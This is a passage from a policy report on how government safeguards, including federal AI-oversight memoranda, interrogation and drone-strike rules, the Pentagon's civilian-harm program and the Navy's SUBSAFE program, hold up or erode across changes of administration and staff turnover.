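MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, found that the new memorandum "closely follows" the Biden guidance. It also quoted an official fact sheet that recast chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". These officers also grant the waivers and certify the pilots, and someone whose job is to promote AI may grant exceptions too freely. The conflict partly predates the new memorandum, since Young had also asked the officers to promote innovation while managing risks, but the emphasis has shifted toward promotion.

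### National security: principles kept, procedures dropped

The losses were greater in national security. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which accompanied NSM-25, prohibited nine uses of AI. Some of these prohibitions did little more than repeat existing law, such as the ban on agencies using AI to "unlawfully suppress" free speech.

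Under the framework, agencies could not let AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status. They could use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates. Analysts had to warn readers when an intelligence report they circulated was based solely on AI output. NSPM-11 contains none of these restrictions, nor the framework's prohibition on removing humans from nuclear decisions. Its ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" mostly restates limits that already apply.

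Testing fared better. The White House memorandum demands rigorous tests in general, and it also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and, if Congress funds it, a dedicated test range.

NSPM-11 is much vaguer than the framework about what people must do. The phrase "human oversight" appears once, in a complaint that America's competitors neglect it. The framework had required agencies to make specific people accountable for AI-based decisions, set up a way to refer risky uses to senior leaders, and protect staff who reported misuse. NSPM-11 makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obeying the law and protecting civil liberties, and leaves the details to later guidance.

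The framework's waivers were also easier to monitor. Each expired after a year unless the agency renewed it, and the president's national security adviser had to be notified of it within three days. Departments had to publish their total number of waivers every year. NSPM-11 has no minimum practices to waive, and its only waiver process is for contracts with AI suppliers.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on NSPM-11 justified the change by calling NSM-25, the Biden memorandum, outdated. It said NSM-25 had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single vendors.

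Experts disagree about how much changed. Nguyen and Horowitz assessed the memo separately for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 update of the weapons directive, saw "more continuity than change". Horowitz thought both presidents' memoranda make humans responsible for military AI, but that whether anyone trusts this White House to carry that out is a separate question. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that agencies no longer had a framework of prohibited uses and minimum practices. It also worried that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because noncitizens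 in the United States have constitutional protections too.

Horowitz describes the principles and EPIC describes the procedures, so both can be right. Losing the procedures seems more serious for human oversight, because outsiders can check whether a department published its number of waivers but have no comparable way to check whether a commander took responsibility for an AI system's advice.

Some of the procedures may yet return. Trump ordered a new policy for national security systems by September 3, 2026, and told its drafters to stay as close to M-25-21 as appropriate. One of the bodies responsible was the Committee on National Security Systems, which Trump re-established in a separate memorandum, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on cybersecurity. Since M-25-21 took most of its practices from M-24-10, safeguards that Biden's budget office wrote could reach the intelligence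 agencies through a Trump memorandum. NSM-25 required its framework to be public as far as feasible, but NSPM-11 sets no such condition for the replacement, so outsiders may not be able to compare the two.

In the civilian case, Vought replaced one text with another on the same day, while Trump withdrew NSM-25 "and associated guidance" first and left the details for later. He did not list the associated guidance, so officials had to work out which of their departments' policies were still in force. Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, wants Congress to put the main elements of NSPM-11, including its accountability mechanisms and the ban on unlawful surveillance, into defense and intelligence legislation.

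### Withdrawn guidance on AI at work

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, also issued guidance for private employers. In May 2022, it explained how hiring software can violate disability law, for example when a timed test screens out someone who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. In May 2023, it published a second document warning employers that they could be liable for discriminatory software even if another company had built it. Both documents disappeared from the agency's website in late January 2025, about a week after the inauguration.

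The EEOC did not have to invite comments, because the documents only explained existing statutes. Those statutes did not change, and a rejected applicant can still sue. But in April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, in which a seemingly neutral test screens out one group more than another and nobody has to prove intent to discriminate. Disparate impact is often the most practical claim against a hiring algorithm. Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so Trump could not repeal it alone, but he could reduce federal enforcement. This non-implementation probably matters more than the missing web pages.

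The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its guidance more openly. In October 2024 it had advised that the law on credit reports also covers many of the algorithmic scores that outside companies sell to employers. Under that reading, an employer needs a worker's permission to obtain such a score and must warn the worker before acting on a bad one. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew the advice in a single notice that covered 67 guidance documents, whereas repealing 67 regulations would probably have taken years.

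### When the courts demand reasons

*Perez*, the Supreme Court's overtime case, allows agencies to withdraw an interpretation without asking for comments, but they may still need a good reason. The leading case on when agencies must justify a reversal is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the Transportation Department required new cars to have airbags or automatic seatbelts. The Reagan administration repealed the requirement in 1981, arguing that drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court found the repeal arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags instead. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented in part, added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for reassessing a regulation, as long as the agency stays within the law and the evidence.

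In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency changing its policy must have good reasons for the new one but need not prove that it is better than the old one. The Court therefore upheld the Federal Communications Commission's new policy of treating even a single swear word on television as potentially indecent.

In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court required the government to give good reasons for ending a policy set by memorandum. The department had created DACA in 2012 without public comment. The program let people who had come to the country illegally as children work and protected them from deportation. About 700,000 people were enrolled when the Trump administration ended it in 2017. The Court ruled 5–4 that the decision was arbitrary because the department had not considered keeping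 the protection from deportation without the other benefits, and had ignored how people had planned their studies, jobs and families around the program.

The Court accepted that the department could end DACA if it gave a better explanation, but the lawsuits kept the program in place until a president who supported it took office. A memorandum from one cabinet secretary had outlasted an administration that tried to end it, much as a regulation might have.

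### Could anyone sue over an AI-oversight memo?

The *Regents* decision would probably not protect much AI-oversight guidance. One reason is that the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the law on arbitrary agency action does not apply to the president. Nobody could therefore have challenged the end of Executive Order 14110 or NSM-25 merely because Trump's reasons were poor.

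OMB is more exposed to lawsuits. In January 2025 it issued a memorandum that froze many federal grants. Nonprofit groups sued, and a judge temporarily blocked much of the freeze the day after the memorandum was issued. OMB withdrew the memorandum a day later. But to have standing in federal court, a plaintiff must show a concrete injury that the challenged action caused and that a court can remedy, and these groups could point to money they were about to lose.

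The disability claimant would have difficulty showing that the removal of a notice requirement injured them. Losing the benefit is an injury, but the removal did not necessarily cause it. The claimant would do better to challenge the denial itself, assuming they knew an AI system was involved.

Disclaimers in the documents also discourage such lawsuits. M-24-10 and M-25-21 both state that they do not create rights or obligations for the public, and Biden's national security framework and Trump's NSPM-11 have similar language. These disclaimers are standard in executive documents and would not automatically defeat a claim that a withdrawal was arbitrary, but they make it harder to argue that anyone was entitled to rely on the safeguards. Few people rely on an agency's testing procedures the way DACA recipients relied on their work permits.

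Federal employees might have the best case. Under the national security framework, they were to receive notice when AI informed an adverse decision about their job or access to classified information and, where practicable, a chance to have a person reconsider it. A union could argue that its members had relied on these safeguards. But it was the president who withdrew the framework, so the union would probably have to find a department that had adopted the safeguards in its own policy and then dropped them without a good explanation.

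Even a successful lawsuit might achieve little, because a court would typically send the decision back to the agency for a better explanation. Vought's memorandum would probably satisfy the *Fox* standard, since it keeps most of the safeguards and gives reasons for the change, mainly that the old requirements were bureaucratic and slowed adoption. A department that abolished human review without explanation would be more vulnerable, if a court agreed to hear the case.

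### How often do new administrations reverse old policies?

There seems to be no systematic count for guidance, partly because no complete list exists. In 2019 Trump ordered agencies to put their guidance in searchable public databases, but Biden revoked that order on his first day in office.

The record for regulations is better. Between 1996 and 2024, Congress used the Congressional Review Act to cancel 20 rules, all of them after a new president had taken over from the other party. Agencies issue thousands of final rules a year, so this was a tiny share, although Congress canceled more than a dozen others in 2025. The figure also leaves out regulations that agencies repealed or rewrote themselves, so it is a poor estimate of how often regulations survive.

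The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked about 250 legal challenges to agency actions under the first Trump administration. Many of the actions were attempts to undo earlier policies. The agencies lost, or backed down after being sued, in more than three-quarters of the cases. The tally covers regulations, guidance and other decisions, but only those that someone had the standing, money and motive to challenge, and few AI-oversight memoranda are likely to meet that condition.

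## Limits on interrogation, drone strikes and civilian harm

Some limits on the US use of force have been through several changes of president, which few AI safeguards are old enough to have done. Three of these limits had very different legal protection under the same presidents. Government lawyers interpreted a law against torture so narrowly that it prohibited almost nothing, and Congress replaced it with a more specific one that appears to have held. The rules for drone strikes away from battlefields were only ever presidential policy, and they have changed with each president since 2017. Congress also required the Pentagon to run a center for protecting civilians. That law is still in force, but the center has lost most of its staff.

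### How lawyers got around the torture ban

In 1994 the United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, even in war, and Congress made torture abroad a federal crime. The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in the offender's custody.

Nobody repealed that law after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions guide the rest of the executive branch, gave the White House a very narrow reading of it. John Yoo drafted most of the memo and Jay Bybee, the head of the office, signed it. They took the definition a few words at a time:

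- "Severe" physical pain had to match the pain of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The lawyers borrowed this comparison from laws on health benefits, which use similar words to define a medical emergency.
- Mental suffering counted only if it caused lasting harm, for months or even years.
- "Specifically intended" meant that severe pain had to be the interrogator's purpose. Knowing that it would follow was not enough.
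- If an interrogation was torture even by this definition, prosecuting someone who had carried it out on the president's wartime orders might be unconstitutional.

They also read the convention as reserving the word "torture" for extreme acts and requiring no criminal penalty for lesser cruelty. A second memo of the same date approved ten techniques for use on one CIA prisoner, Abu Zubaydah. One was waterboarding, in which interrogators pour water over a cloth on the prisoner's face so that he feels he is drowning.

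The first memo leaked in June 2004, soon after the photographs of abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Jack Goldsmith, who by then headed the office, withdrew it, but interrogation practice changed less than the memo's wording did. The replacement memo dropped the comparison with organ failure but left the earlier approvals of particular techniques in place through a footnote. In May 2005 the office approved waterboarding again.

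### From a general ban to a list

Congress responded in December 2005 with the Detainee Treatment Act. The act restricted interrogations of anyone in the Pentagon's custody to the techniques listed in the Army Field Manual, a published handbook. It also banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of any prisoner of the US government, anywhere in the world. Officials had argued that the convention's ban on such treatment did not protect foreigners whom the United States held abroad.

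The CIA was subject only to the second limit, the ban on cruel treatment. In 2007 the Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that whether treatment was cruel depended partly on the circumstances, including how much the government needed the information. It approved six techniques for the agency, including keeping prisoners awake for up to four days. Congress passed a bill in 2008 that would have held the CIA to the manual as well, but President George W. Bush vetoed it.

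President Obama imposed that restriction by executive order two days after taking office in 2009. He also told interrogators not to rely on the Justice Department's Bush-era opinions on interrogation. In 2015 Senators John McCain, a Republican who had been tortured as a prisoner in Vietnam, and Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, put the restriction into the annual defense act. The Senate approved their amendment by 78 votes to 21. The law limits all US agencies to the manual when they interrogate prisoners in an armed conflict, but lets law enforcement agencies such as the FBI use their own noncoercive methods.

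The 2015 law's obvious weak point is that the Pentagon writes the manual. Congress partly addressed this by barring the manual from involving the use or threat of force and requiring the Pentagon to publish any revision 30 days before it takes effect. A determined lawyer could still look for a loophole, but it is much harder to argue that waterboarding is on a list that omits it than to argue about the meaning of "severe".

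### Why waterboarding did not return in 2017

Donald Trump campaigned on bringing back waterboarding and "a hell of a lot worse". Within a week of his 2017 inauguration, newspapers published a draft order that would have revoked Obama's order on interrogation. The draft also called for a review of whether to revise the Army's interrogation manual and restart a CIA interrogation program overseas. The White House disowned the draft, and Trump never signed it.

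McCain responded to the draft by saying "the law is the law". Mike Pompeo, Trump's choice to run the CIA, had already promised senators that he would obey the existing limits and refuse an order to exceed them. If Obama's order had been the only obstacle, Trump could have revoked it that week. But because of the statute, the administration needed to either win a vote in Congress or revise the manual while staying within the ban on force.

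People inside the government also resisted. John Brennan, Obama's last CIA director, said in 2016 that the agency would not waterboard anyone under his leadership, whoever gave the order. Trump said he had been struck by James Mattis's view that a pack of cigarettes and a couple of beers worked better than torture. Trump still thought torture worked, but agreed to let Mattis, his first defense secretary, overrule him.

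Officials who resisted without a specific law behind them had failed before. In 2002 and 2003, senior military lawyers and Alberto Mora, the Navy's top civilian lawyer, objected to harsh interrogation at Guantánamo Bay, and FBI agents refused to take part. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld withdrew some techniques but approved a new set a few months later, and the CIA's interrogation program continued.

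The statute cannot be the whole explanation either, because the practice ended long before Congress passed it. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2014 report, the CIA last used its harsh techniques in November 2007. The committee found that press leaks, reluctant foreign governments and legal worries had largely ended the program by 2006. By 2017 the United States was also capturing far fewer people it might want to interrogate.

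Mattis left at the end of 2018, and no public evidence emerged that the CIA resumed these methods in the rest of Trump's first term. This is weak evidence that the law mattered more than Mattis's influence. More likely both mattered, since the law gave reluctant officials a simple reason to refuse and made it harder to find a lawyer who would say the methods were legal. Fear of prison probably mattered less, because the 2015 law has no criminal penalty of its own and the Justice Department ended its investigation of CIA interrogations in 2012 without charging anyone.

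### Four drone-strike policies in twelve years

Congress never passed a similar law for drone strikes. Presidents have set their own rules for attacks on suspected terrorists outside recognized war zones, in countries such as Yemen and Somalia.

| Policy | Who approves a strike | Required certainty about civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Obama, May 2013 | Senior officials from several agencies review each proposed target; the president decides if they disagree or if the target is American | "Near certainty" that the strike will not injure or kill any |
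| Trump, October 2017 | The White House approves general rules for each country, and commanders choose targets within them | Near certainty as the default, but some countries' rules asked only for "reasonable certainty" about adult men |
| Biden, October 2022 | The president approves each person added to the target list, with exceptions such as self-defense | Near certainty, for men as well as women and children |
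| Trump, early 2025 | Commanders, with less White House control, according to press reports | Not public |

The requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians lasted longer than the rules on who had to approve strikes. Trump kept it as a default in 2017 but no longer required commanders to get Washington's approval for each target. Biden suspended Trump's rules on his first day in office and required White House approval for strikes until his administration finished a replacement in October 2022. In February 2025 CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had loosened the limits again and widened the range of people commanders could target.

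Outsiders often learned the details of these changes years later. The government released Obama's text in 2016. It released Trump's first one in 2021, after he had left office, so voters could not have read it in 2018.

The changes probably had some effect on how often the military attacked. US Africa Command announced 35 strikes in Somalia in 2017, 63 in 2019, and none during Biden's first six months. But other things changed too. Trump had already exempted parts of Somalia from the Obama rules in March 2017, before writing new ones. Just before leaving office, he also withdrew most US troops from the country, leaving fewer ground operations to support. Commanders did not seek White House approval for the strike that ended the pause in July 2021, because they treated it as defense of a partner force.

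Public reporting of deaths from strikes, a related safeguard, was partly protected by law. In 2016 Obama ordered the government to publish a yearly count of deaths from strikes outside war zones, including CIA strikes. Trump revoked that requirement in 2019. Congress had also required the Pentagon to report each year on civilians killed in its operations, which the president could not revoke. The public therefore lost mainly the figures on CIA strikes, which no statute required anyone to publish.

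Exceptions to the near-certainty standard can matter as much as the standard itself. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker's car for a bomber's. General Kenneth McKenzie, who oversaw the operation, said the military had acted in self-defense under the lower standard of reasonable certainty. An Air Force investigator found that the strike team had interpreted what it saw to fit its expectations.

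### The civilian-protection center

In January 2022, after the Kabul strike and newspaper investigations of earlier ones, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce such mistakes. The Pentagon published it that August, with 11 objectives and 133 actions to complete by the end of September 2025. Much of it addressed errors made before anyone fires a weapon. For example, analysts would study the civilian surroundings of possible targets, and "red teams" would challenge a command's assumptions about a target before a strike.

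The plan was guidance, but Congress had put parts of the work into law. A 2018 act required a senior Pentagon official to write a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The defense act for fiscal 2023 required the secretary of defense to operate a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commands, trains their staff and collects lessons from past strikes.

The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had made progress on the plan up to February 2025. The center was running, the Joint Staff had revised eight of the military's main doctrine publications, and a database for recording civilian harm was due to start operating that October. Six or seven of the 11 objectives were mostly complete (the inspector general's own counts differ).

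Some of the problems began under the administration that wrote the plan. Fourteen parts of the department told investigators they struggled to hire and train qualified people. The steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, more than two years into the plan. It also relied on offices to report their own progress, in a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. Ten actions already looked likely to miss the deadline before the new leaders made any changes.

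In February 2025 the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each sent Hegseth proposals to abolish or greatly reduce the center. The Army also wanted to scrap the plan and the department's policy on civilian harm. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center, and in June it proposed a budget that cut the program's funding and jobs.

Hegseth had announced no decision on any of this by April 2026, but the department had already scaled the work back. The steering committee stopped meeting. The Army stopped paying for instructors to train red teams and for the database, which was supposed to serve three of the center's nine legal purposes. One regional or functional command had lost most of its civilian-harm staff by March 2025, and an official at another did not want to spend money on a program that might soon change. By the end of September 2025,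 the department had not fully completed any of the 11 objectives.

Estimates of the remaining staff vary slightly. In July, The Intercept (2026) cited a report that the center had gone from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. The law and policy journal Just Security reported a fall from nearly 40 to seven, and said that the wider program had a tenth of its original staff left and that several commands had lost their whole teams. The center lost around 80% of its people, while the Pentagon as a whole eliminated about 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, roughly 10% of the total, according to an audit described by Army Times (2026). The audit did not evaluate how those cuts affected readiness or workload.

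Just Security reports that Congress appropriated $11.6 million for the work although the Pentagon had cut the program from its budget request. The law requiring the center also remained in force. The center still shrank, even though Congress had refused its consent as a second decision-maker, which is what supporters of codification would hope for.

### Did the Pentagon break the law?

The Pentagon says it has obeyed both statutes. Its under secretary for policy told the inspector general that the center still had a full-time staff and that the department had appointed the senior official the law requires. He added that the center should reflect the priorities of current leaders, and he declined to write a compliance plan. The Joint Staff also said the department was meeting its legal duties.

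The inspector general disagreed but did not find a violation. Investigators concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy on civilian harm, which the 2018 act requires it to have and follow. They wrote that appointing an official was not enough, because the act also requires that official to make sure the policy works. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told Army leaders at a hearing, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). A former head of harm assessments at the center called the inspector general's findings a "whitewash" in an interview with The Intercept (2026).

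The dispute is hard to settle because the law requires the Pentagon to operate a center and lists its purposes, but apparently sets no minimum size. Nine people can answer emails and hold a training course, but they may not be able to advise every US command during a major war. The under secretary's argument does not depend on whether they can.

This helps explain why the interrogation statute did better. It forbids an act, so complying costs almost no money, and breaking it would require specific people to knowingly do something illegal to a specific prisoner. The center needs a budget and new recruits every year, and it can fail because a vacancy goes unfilled or a committee does not meet. Because Hegseth never announced a decision, a court would have had little to review, even if someone had standing to sue. The inspector general can publish findings and make recommendations but cannot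 hire anyone.

Many safeguards on AI resemble the center more than the interrogation ban, because they depend on paid testers, auditors or reviewers.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 165 civilians, many of them children (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026). Later reports put the toll at 175 or more, including about 120 children (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Colleagues Demand Pentagon Release Long-Awaited Report On U.S. Bombing*, 2026).

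There is strong evidence that the United States struck the school, but the Pentagon had not accepted responsibility five months later, according to Airwars's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had reached the preliminary finding that an American Tomahawk missile hit the school because of a targeting mistake. The school building had once been part of the Iranian base next door. Officers at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, reportedly set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources also told Reuters (2026) about outdated data. Everyone who described the findings spoke anonymously, and the final findings could differ.

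Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the reported use of old intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require. No court has ruled on this legal accusation.

Later reports suggest that the military had some chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reported that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report in which three sources said that the targeting software displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts can be true, since officers may have known that their information was old without seeing the note about this building.

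It is less clear whether AI contributed to the strike on the school. Claude reportedly helped organize the first day's attacks while working inside Maven, a Palantir targeting system, according to The Decoder. The school was on the US target list, but sources gave the Washington Post differing accounts of why (republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Just Security reported that investigators were considering human error, an AI-assisted mapping system or both, and that officials thought an AI cause unlikely. Old data could have led to the strike without any AI. An AI system using the same database could also have repeated the error, and producing target lists faster would leave less time to notice it, but neither possibility shows that AI was involved.

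The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons would have made little difference, because officers chose these coordinates and the missile flew to them. A person was in the loop, at least formally. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control when AI recommends targets and shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Democratic lawmakers have separately complained to defense officials that the Pentagon put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations (Law360, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

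A fully staffed civilian-harm program might have prevented the strike, though no published finding links the missing staff to it. The program was designed for this kind of error. The 2022 plan aimed to reduce mistaken identification of targets, and a red team might well have asked when anyone had last checked what the building was. Joint Staff and command officials had warned the inspector general that cutting the program would raise the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes. But the analyst's note was already in the wrong system in 2023 and 2024, when the program was growing, and nobody fixed that.

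The cuts more clearly affected what happened afterward. In May the top US commander for the Iran war said the military could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept pointed out that the unfinished database could have helped with that. The center was also developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm, according to the report The Intercept cited in July. Such a tool might help nine people get through more cases, but they would also have less time to check its work.

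The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command. KEYT reported that, according to members of Congress, the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command then held on to it. In a letter released by Senator Schiff's office (2026), Gillibrand and 24 other senators demanded the full text by July 20, along with an unclassified version for the public. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the findings until after the November 3 elections at the earliest. The findings had reportedly been nearly finished for months. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released them.

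## Submarine safety, the space shuttle and laboratory groups

The Pentagon's civilian-protection center declined even though a statute required it to exist. The Navy set up its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, on its own authority and could end it the same way, yet the program has run since 1963, through twelve changes of president. NASA also had strict internal requirements for the space shuttle, but it came to accept repeated breaches of them, and 14 astronauts died in two accidents.

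The people who began these practices left long ago, so someone had to pass the practices on. Psychologists have studied a simple version of this problem, in which a small group has a practice and its members leave one at a time.

### How long a planted norm lasts

In a completely dark room, a small stationary light appears to move. Sherif, the psychologist who turned this illusion into a research method, pointed out in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* that even people who know the light is fixed see it move. They can see nothing else to judge its position by, so they readily follow what others report.

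Jacobs and Campbell used the illusion in 1961 to plant a false belief and see how long it lasted. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a version in which three people sat in the dark and called out how far the light had moved. Two were the experimenters' confederates and reported about 15 inches, when people judging alone usually say about four. The third, unaware of this, came to give similarly large estimates. The experimenters then replaced the confederates with newcomers, one at a time, and went on replacing members. Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) report in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that the exaggeration lasted for about four or five replacements after the last confederate had left, and then estimates returned to normal.

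The false figure therefore persisted after the people who introduced it had left, because people who had never met them passed it on. But each newcomer could also see the light and moved the estimate a little closer to what they saw. If each newcomer kept a hypothetical 70% of the exaggeration, only 17% would remain after five replacements. Unlike the norm in the survival calculation, this one weakened a little with each replacement, without anyone deciding to drop it.

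In 1971 Weick and Gilfillan tested whether groups keep an easy practice longer than a hard one. Their groups played a game in which each member picked a number without conferring, and the numbers had to add up to a target. The experimenters taught the first members one of two methods that worked equally well. Groups that started with the easy method kept it as members came and went, while groups that started with the hard one gradually abandoned it. In 1976 MacNeil and Sherif returned to the moving-light experiment and found that a planted norm faded faster the further it was from what people would have said on their own.

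That is discouraging for safety checks, which take effort and usually find nothing wrong. Checks also mostly protect people other than the checker, and *The cultural transmission of cooperative norms* cites earlier evidence that people adopt selfish norms more readily than cooperative ones.

Some conditions made norms last longer. In 1977 Zucker repeated the moving-light experiment but told some participants to think of the group as an organization or an office, which carries on while its staff change. These participants passed on the false figure more faithfully. Levitt and March (1988) similarly argued that real organizations keep lessons in routines that can survive a good deal of turnover. Routines can preserve mistakes equally well, just as Zucker's participants preserved a false figure.

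A practice is also more likely to last if people can easily see its benefits. In *Cultural evolution in laboratory microsocieties*, Baum, Richerson and colleagues had 278 students solve anagrams in groups of four, replacing one member every 12 minutes for 10 to 15 rounds. Solving a red card paid each member 10 cents. A blue card paid 25 cents but forced the group to pause. An anagram took about a minute, so when the pause was three minutes, each member could earn 40 cents from red cards in the time it took to earn 25 from a blue one. All six groups in that condition strongly preferred red by the fourth round. With a two-minute pause, red was only slightly better (30 cents against 25), and two of the six groups later shifted heavily toward blue.

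A safety check rarely gives feedback that clear. It takes a little effort every day but helps only on the day it prevents an accident, so people can conclude from experience that skipping it is fine.

The way people pass on a practice also affects how stable it is. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 2003 experiment by Schotter and Sopher in which successive pairs played a game with two options. Players who received advice and reasons from their predecessors settled into stable conventions, while those who saw only a record of earlier choices and winnings kept switching.

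A habit passed from one person to the next can change when the surroundings do. In *Behavior and illusions*, Benvenuti, Toledo and colleagues (2018) established a habit of clicking on a rectangle when it showed one color and stopping when it showed another, although points arrived whether or not people clicked. Each person watched the previous one and then took over. When the colors stayed the same, 11 of 12 people kept to the pattern. When the experimenters changed the colors at every handover, all 16 people kept clicking, but during both colors. A review procedure could similarly persist but lose its original distinctions when the technology under review changes.

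Letting newcomers talk may help them cope. *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026) describes a much larger experiment, in which 1,348 people inherited strategies for a joint task and worked in pairs. Pairs that could stop halfway and plan again improved more than those that could not. But this result is about performance, and a pair that improves an inherited strategy may also be abandoning it.

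These results don't show how many years a norm would last. The participants were mostly strangers who spent an hour or less together, with no careers at stake and no boss who wanted the norm gone. Mesoudi and Whiten add that the replacement studies that seemed to show groups improving on inherited methods lacked a comparison with people working alone for the same time, so some groups may have rediscovered a good method instead of inheriting it. Sherif's *On the Relevance of Social Psychology* criticized the whole field more harshly, arguing that an experiment is itself a social situation and that the researcher "stages his own scenario" by choosing what to include and measure. The experiments help identify ways in which a norm can fade, but finding out whether those ways matter in a shipyard requires studying shipyards.

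### The loss of the *Thresher*

On April 10, 1963, the USS *Thresher*, then the most advanced submarine in the US fleet, sank during a deep test dive with 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction of the sinking in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. A pipe joint probably failed and let water into the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by forcing air into the ballast tanks, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

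The Navy had already had a warning about the *Thresher*'s silver-brazed joints, about 3,000 of which were exposed to full sea pressure. During the submarine's last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on the understanding that the testing would not delay the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. If the rest were no better, more than 400 joints were substandard.

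The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking and issued its certification criteria that December. The program has a deliberately narrow purpose, which is to keep water out of a submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water comes in. It does not cover weapons, fire, the reactor or the success of the mission. A new submarine goes through these steps:

1. The Navy writes the SUBSAFE requirements into the shipyard's contract.
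2. Workers record what they did to every part that matters for watertightness or recovery, and sign the record.
3. Auditors check a planned sample of the work, including some of the installed equipment.
4. The program manager presents the complete file to a senior official, who decides whether the submarine may start sea trials.
5. After the trials, a second review decides whether it may operate without restrictions.

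The Navy will not certify work on a submarine if the record of it is missing, however good the work is. It requires records for the rest of the submarine's life, and anyone who opens up a certified system has to sign for restoring it.

The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, and so may sometimes want an exception, but only a separate technical authority can grant one. This authority is made up of experts whom the Navy formally appoints for particular subjects and holds accountable for their decisions. A third office manages the safety program and audits everyone who does SUBSAFE work, including Navy headquarters. All three attend the certification meeting, and any of them can stop it until someone resolves the problem.

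### The record before and after

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. From then until Sullivan testified in October 2003, it lost only the USS *Scorpion*, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard. The *Scorpion* did not have SUBSAFE certification, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that the program would not have addressed. The Navy had never lost a certified submarine at the time of his testimony, and it does not appear to have lost one since.

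The long baseline makes SUBSAFE look somewhat more effective than it was, because it includes the primitive boats of the First World War. After 1945, accidents sank only three US submarines up to and including the *Thresher*, or one every six years. Even at that rate, the Navy could have expected six or seven losses over the next 40 years. If accidents struck at random, the chance of one or none would have been about 1%. Better designs and better-trained crews surely account for part of the improvement, but there is no comparison group to show how much.

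SUBSAFE also nearly faded. In 1984, 21 years into the program, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation. Audits were finding discrepancies, and some components had failed. Senior reviewers concluded that past success had made people complacent and that they were starting to see the standards "as goals vice [instead of] hard requirements". The Navy set up the independent safety and audit office in September 1985, while the problems were still limited to paperwork and faulty parts. The loss of a space shuttle four months later made the review more urgent.

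### O-rings and foam

The shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, on the program's 25th mission. Its two booster rockets were built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. Engineers first found an eroded ring in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. They studied it, concluded that the seal still had a comfortable margin, and kept flying. By 1985 they were finding damage after most flights. That summer NASA formally made the problem a bar to launching, then waived the bar before each later flight.

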